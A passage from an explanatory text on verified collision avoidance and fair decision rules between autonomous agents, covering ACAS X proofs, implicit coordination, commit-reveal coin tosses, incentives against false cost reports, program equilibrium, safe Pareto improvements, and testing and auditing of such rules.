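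A computer can't check every future moment one by one in flight, so it needs an equivalent formula without the words "for every t". Deriving one for ACAS X took a lot of manual work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) automates this step for vehicles modelled with a real size rather than as single points. The method traces the vehicle's outermost corners along its path and adds a check wherever different corners become outermost. It assumes that the vehicle doesn't rotate, so it would have to be extended to cover a lorry swerving off a road.

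### Matching manoeuvres without messages

TCAS II needs a coordination message because each computer works out only what its own aircraft should do, and the two may choose the same direction. NASA researchers Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle showed in *Coordination Logic for Repulsive Resolution Maneuvers* that the aircraft can do without the message if each computer also does the calculation from the other aircraft's perspective. They call this implicit coordination.

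Suppose aircraft A is above aircraft B. Each computer works out how far apart they would pass if only A climbed and if only B descended. If the smaller distance is enough, A climbs and B descends. If not, each computer considers the reverse, with A descending and B climbing. Both computers have the same data and make the same calculation, so they choose matching directions. The researchers proved this for turns as well as for climbs and descents.

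The proof assumes that both computers have accurate positions and velocities for the same moment. When the two options are almost equally good, a small error in one computer's data could lead both aircraft to climb. The general version of the algorithm also gives no direction if neither option keeps the aircraft a minimum distance apart, so an emergency protocol would need a fallback for that case.

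Neither proof is about fairness. In the ACAS X game, the ownship does all the avoiding, and its fuel use and delay aren't counted. The same kind of proof could show that a rule is safe even if it always makes lorry B swerve.

### A specification for two lorries

On the one-lane road, swerving costs A's firm 60 and B's firm 80, and a crash costs each of them 100, in thousands of dollars. Let a and b be the swerving costs that the two agents report, and p(a, b) the probability that A swerves. Otherwise B does. The firms could require five properties:

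| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | The lorries never touch, as long as their steering, sensors and clocks work within stated limits | If the assumptions hold, distance(t) > 0 for every t |
| Deadline | Each agent reaches a decision or starts its fallback before T, the last moment for swerving | For each agent, decided(t) or fallback(t) for some t < T |
| Symmetry | Exchanging the two firms' data exchanges their outcomes | p(a, b) = 1 − p(b, a) |
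| Cap | Neither firm's expected loss exceeds its agreed limit, K | 60p ≤ K for A, and 80(1 − p) ≤ K for B |
| Honesty | A firm can't reduce its expected loss with a false report | s × p(s, b) ≤ s × p(a, b) for every true cost s and false report a, and likewise for B |

A simple rule can secure the first two properties even when messages get lost. Each lorry swerves unless it holds the other's signed promise to swerve, and a lorry that has signed such a promise always swerves. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. At least one lorry always swerves, because A stays on the road only if it holds B's promise, and in that case B swerves.

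If a promise gets lost, both lorries swerve and the firms lose 140 in total, but they don't crash. As in the two generals problem, no exchange of messages can guarantee that the agents agree, but under this rule a failure to agree only wastes money. An agent could still cheat by staying on the road without a promise, so the firms would also need penalties.

The equal-expected-loss rule, p = b/(a + b), is symmetric. It gives A a 0.571 chance of swerving, which would become 0.429 if the firms swapped costs. But a symmetric rule can still be unfair. Always giving priority to the larger fleet is symmetric, because swapping the two firms' data would swap their outcomes, but the firm with the smaller fleet would lose every time. The specification therefore also has to list which facts the rule may use.

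Caps can conflict. If each firm insisted on an expected loss of at most 20, A could swerve at most a third of the time and B at most a quarter, so in the remaining meetings neither would swerve. Without payments, the lowest cap both firms can have is 34.3, which is each firm's expected loss when the two are equal. A cap on the expected loss also doesn't limit the actual loss, since B's firm still loses 80 whenever its lorry swerves.

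### Exact ties

If both lorries would lose 70 by swerving and are alike in every other relevant way, symmetry requires p(70, 70) = 1 − p(70, 70), so p must be one half. But a deterministic rule always gives the same output for the same data, so its p can only be 0 or 1. So no deterministic rule can be symmetric and also settle an exact tie in which one lorry must swerve and the other must not.

Ties are harmless when the same action works for both sides. For instance, two aircraft that meet head-on can both turn right. But in the NASA algorithm, two aircraft at exactly the same altitude each count as the higher one, so they would either both climb or both descend.

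The firms can break a tie with an arbitrary label, such as a transponder address, if they accept that the label will always favour the same lorry. Otherwise both lorries must use the same random draw. If each tossed its own coin, they would choose the same action half the time.

Exact ties are rare with real measurements, but near-ties are more common and can also cause trouble. If each agent relies on its own measurements, one may find that A's cost is slightly higher while the other finds that B's is higher. The agents should therefore exchange their figures first, then both calculate from the same set.

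### Tossing a coin by radio

If one agent makes the draw, the other has to trust it. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) illustrates the problem with a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. If one calls heads and the other then announces the result, the caller can't tell whether the other tossed a coin.

The solution is for one side to commit to a choice before hearing the other's. In a modern version, the first agent sends a fingerprint of its choice, a short code from a standard function. The same choice always produces the same code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code or find a different choice that fits it. The lorries could use this to make a draw that sends A off the road four times in seven, which is the 0.571 of equal expected loss:

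1. A's agent picks a random whole number from 0 to 6, adds a long random string and sends a fingerprint of the two together. Without the string, B's agent could try all seven numbers and see which one fits.
2. B's agent picks its own random number from 0 to 6 and sends it openly.
3. A's agent reveals its number and string, and B's agent checks them against the fingerprint.
4. Both agents add the two numbers and subtract 7 if the total is 7 or more. A swerves if the result is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and B swerves if it is 4, 5 or 6.

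A's agent can't change its number after seeing B's, and B's agent picks without knowing A's. So the draw has the right odds if at least one agent picks at random.

The weakness is that A's agent learns the result first. If A has lost, its agent can stop responding and claim the radio failed. Chung, Guo and colleagues note in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that no two-party toss can be completely fair if one side can quit early. Spreading the toss over many rounds reduces the advantage but never removes it, and each extra round takes time.

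The signed-promise rule is a safer remedy than counting quitting as losing, which could cause a crash. Suppose A wins and reveals its number, but the message gets lost. If quitting counts as losing, B's agent concludes that A has quit, so A must swerve. A's agent expects B to swerve, and both lorries stay on the road. Under the signed-promise rule, neither lorry would hold a promise, so both would swerve. A would also gain nothing by quitting after a loss, since it would still have to swerve. A's agent could only make things worse for B, or cheat openly by staying on the road.

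If the agents used a public source of random numbers, neither could disrupt the draw by quitting. They could combine the latest published number with the two lorries' serial numbers and use the result as their draw. They would need to receive the number in time. It would also have to be published after the lorries had committed to the meeting, because otherwise an agent that saw it was about to lose could slow down and arrive after the next number was published.

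### False reports

A fair draw doesn't help if the figures behind it are false. Suppose A's agent reports that swerving costs 120 instead of 60. Under the equal-expected-loss rule, A's chance of swerving falls from 0.571 to 0.4. Its firm's true expected loss falls from 34.3 to 24, while B's rises from 34.3 to 48. A larger exaggeration helps A more, and a report of 1,000 would cut its expected loss to 4.4. If both firms double their figures, A's chance of swerving returns to 0.571, so exaggeration by everyone else hurts only the firms that report honestly.

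Without payments or checks on the reports, a fair coin toss is the only symmetric lottery that gives no reward for lying. A's firm wants p, the probability that A swerves, to be as low as possible, however much it would lose by swerving. If one report gave a lower p than another, A's agent would do better to send it, so p can't depend on what A reports. By the same argument, p can't depend on what B reports, so it is the same for all reports. Because the lottery is symmetric, p must be one half.

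On this road, the firms' total loss averages 70 under the coin toss and 68.6 under equal expected loss, so ignoring the reports adds very little. If A lost only 5 by swerving, the averages would be 42.5 and 9.4, and ignoring the reports would be very wasteful.

If the firms can pay each other, they can share the actual repair bill in fixed percentages, as described for general average. Other remedies make the figures harder to falsify. For example, an inspector could value each lorry once a year and sign a certificate for its agent to send. That would work for facts that rarely change, such as the lorry's market value or its brakes, but not for what it is carrying today or how deep the ditch is.

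A regulator could instead publish a table that gives every lorry of the same class the same loss. The agents would only have to report the class, which the lorry's registration papers could confirm. But the table would be wrong for many lorries, and firms would lobby to have their favourite models put in a class with a high listed loss.

Audits can use the real repair bill, but A's firm has one only if A swerves, and A swerves less often the more its agent exaggerates. The lie of 120 saves A's firm 10.3 per meeting. With that lie, A swerves 40% of the time, so if an auditor checks the bill after every swerve, the fine must exceed 25.7 to make the lie unprofitable. If the agent reports 1,000, A swerves only 7% of the time and the fine must exceed 403.

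In both cases, that is about 43 cents per dollar of exaggeration. The figure depends on the two firms' costs but is always less than a dollar, so a fine of one dollar per dollar of exaggeration would be enough, provided the auditor can trust the bill. A garage owned by A's firm could make the bill match the lie. Honest estimates can also be wrong, so comparing a firm's reports with its bills over many incidents would be fairer than fining it for every mistake.

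### Programs that read each other

The firms could also bind their agents before the lorries meet. One approach uses programs that can read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a pair of such programs in which neither side could do better by replacing only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this program CliqueBot.

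Each lorry could run a similar program that follows the draw if the other lorry's program is identical and otherwise stays on the road. If A's firm installed a different program, B would stay on the road, and A's firm would lose at least 60 instead of an expected 34.3. B's firm would lose at least 80 by switching, so neither firm has a reason to change its program.

But if one firm's update changes a single character of its program, both lorries stay on the road and crash. Making them swerve when the programs differ would be safe, but then a firm could win every time by installing a program that always stays. It is better to deter this with a fine after the event than with the threat of a crash.

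Programs can also cooperate without being identical. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots both find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify results about such programs.

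Each lorry's program would look for a proof that the other program obeys the draw. This is realistic if the decision rule is short and both firms publish it, but not for a rival's entire driving system. Duclaux and colleagues point out that outsiders can often send questions to a deployed model but can't see inside it.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as approximate readers of the other side's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models could do this by asking them whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Models did worse on programs that used randomness, as a program that drew lots would. Newer models are stronger, but even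 a tenth of that error rate would be too high when a mistake means a crash, and a dishonest firm could write its code to mislead the models.

### Improvements that need no prediction

Firms may be unable to predict how their agents would bargain. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that leave every principal at least as well off however the agents play. In their example, two countries each send a representative to settle who gets an oil-rich desert. If both representatives demand it with an army behind them, the countries go to war and each receives a payoff of −3.

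The countries could tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The representatives then face the same choices as before and should make the same demands, but a clash without armies is really worth 1 to each country. This works only if each country can see the other's instructions, the instructions are binding, and the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way.

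*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. When the two programs' usual choices would lead to a bad result, both switch to a better one they have agreed on. For example, two lorry programs that would both stay on the road could switch to the draw.

Verifying that an agent treats a harmless clash as a war is hard without seeing how it makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids this problem by having the agents fight out the conflict in messages. The principals promise in advance what they will do after each result. Anyone can check afterwards, without reading code, whether they kept their promises, so a court could enforce them.

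In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments and an outside investor. In a version for the lorries, each agent would send either "swerve" or "stay" without seeing the other's message. Whatever they sent, only A would actually swerve, at a cost of 60. The firms would then make payments so that each lost what it would have lost if the lorries had done what the messages said. The investor would get whatever was left after the repairs:

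| Messages | Loss to A's firm | Loss to B's firm | Left for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "swerve", B "stay" | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A "stay", B "swerve" | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Both "swerve" | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Both "stay" | 100 | 100 | 140 |

The investor would buy the right to this money in advance, and the firms would split the price. If the agents chose at random as in the Chicken equilibrium, with both staying in 48% of meetings, the right would be worth 80 on average. If the investor paid 80, each firm would receive 40, and their expected losses would fall from 60 and 80 to 20 and 40, with no real crashes.

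The scheme depends on the agents being as stubborn about a crash on paper as they would be about a real one. The investor also profits when they clash, so it must have no way to influence them. The result may also be unfair. Without the investor, payments could cut the possible losses of B's firm from 80 and 100 to 60 and 75 while leaving those of A's firm unchanged. When several improvements are possible, the firms have to bargain over which to adopt, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this harder.

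### What to prove, test and audit

The decision rule is the best candidate for proof because it can be very short. It takes two reports, a random draw and any signed promise, and outputs an instruction to swerve or stay on the road. A proof checker could confirm for every possible input that the rule is symmetric, that two lorries that follow it never both stay on the road, and that it finishes within a fixed number of steps. Engineers would still have to establish how long each step takes on the lorry's computer.

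A proof about the published rule is useless if a firm installs a different one. Each lorry could send a fingerprint of its program, but a dishonest firm could send the expected fingerprint while running another program. A tamper-resistant chip that computed the fingerprint itself would make this harder.

A learned model, such as one that estimates the damage from pictures of the ditch, is usually too large and complicated for this kind of proof, so engineers have to test it statistically. If the model has no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 emergencies would therefore take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The result applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and engineers may have to repeat the trials after a software update.

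Engineers can also test for favouritism by giving a language model each case twice, with the two firms' data exchanged, and checking whether its decision switches firms too. In exact ties, it should send each lorry off the road half the time. In 1,000 such ties, about 470 to 530 decisions for A would be consistent with a fair choice. Detecting a bias as small as 51 to 49 would take at least 10,000 ties.

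The firms don't have to prove everything about a model if a short rule limits what it can do. For example, the middle car followed its learned braking plan only when a simple calculation predicted that the plan would cause no more harm than constant braking. The lorries' model could similarly estimate costs while the short rule made the decision. A bad estimate could then make the wrong lorry swerve, but it couldn't make both stay.

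An audit would have to establish whether the estimate matched the real damage, or whether a sensor reported ice that wasn't there. Each lorry should record its sensor data, its steering commands and every message, including the other lorry's signed messages, so that neither firm can rewrite the exchange later. The two lorries will have filmed the same stretch of road from opposite ends, which makes it harder to fake a recording. Firms can still dispute a repair estimate for months, but it is easy to check for the most dangerous kind of cheating, which is staying on the road without the other lorry's signed promise to swerve. If a firm's lorry stayed on the road and the firm can't produce that promise, its agent broke the rule.
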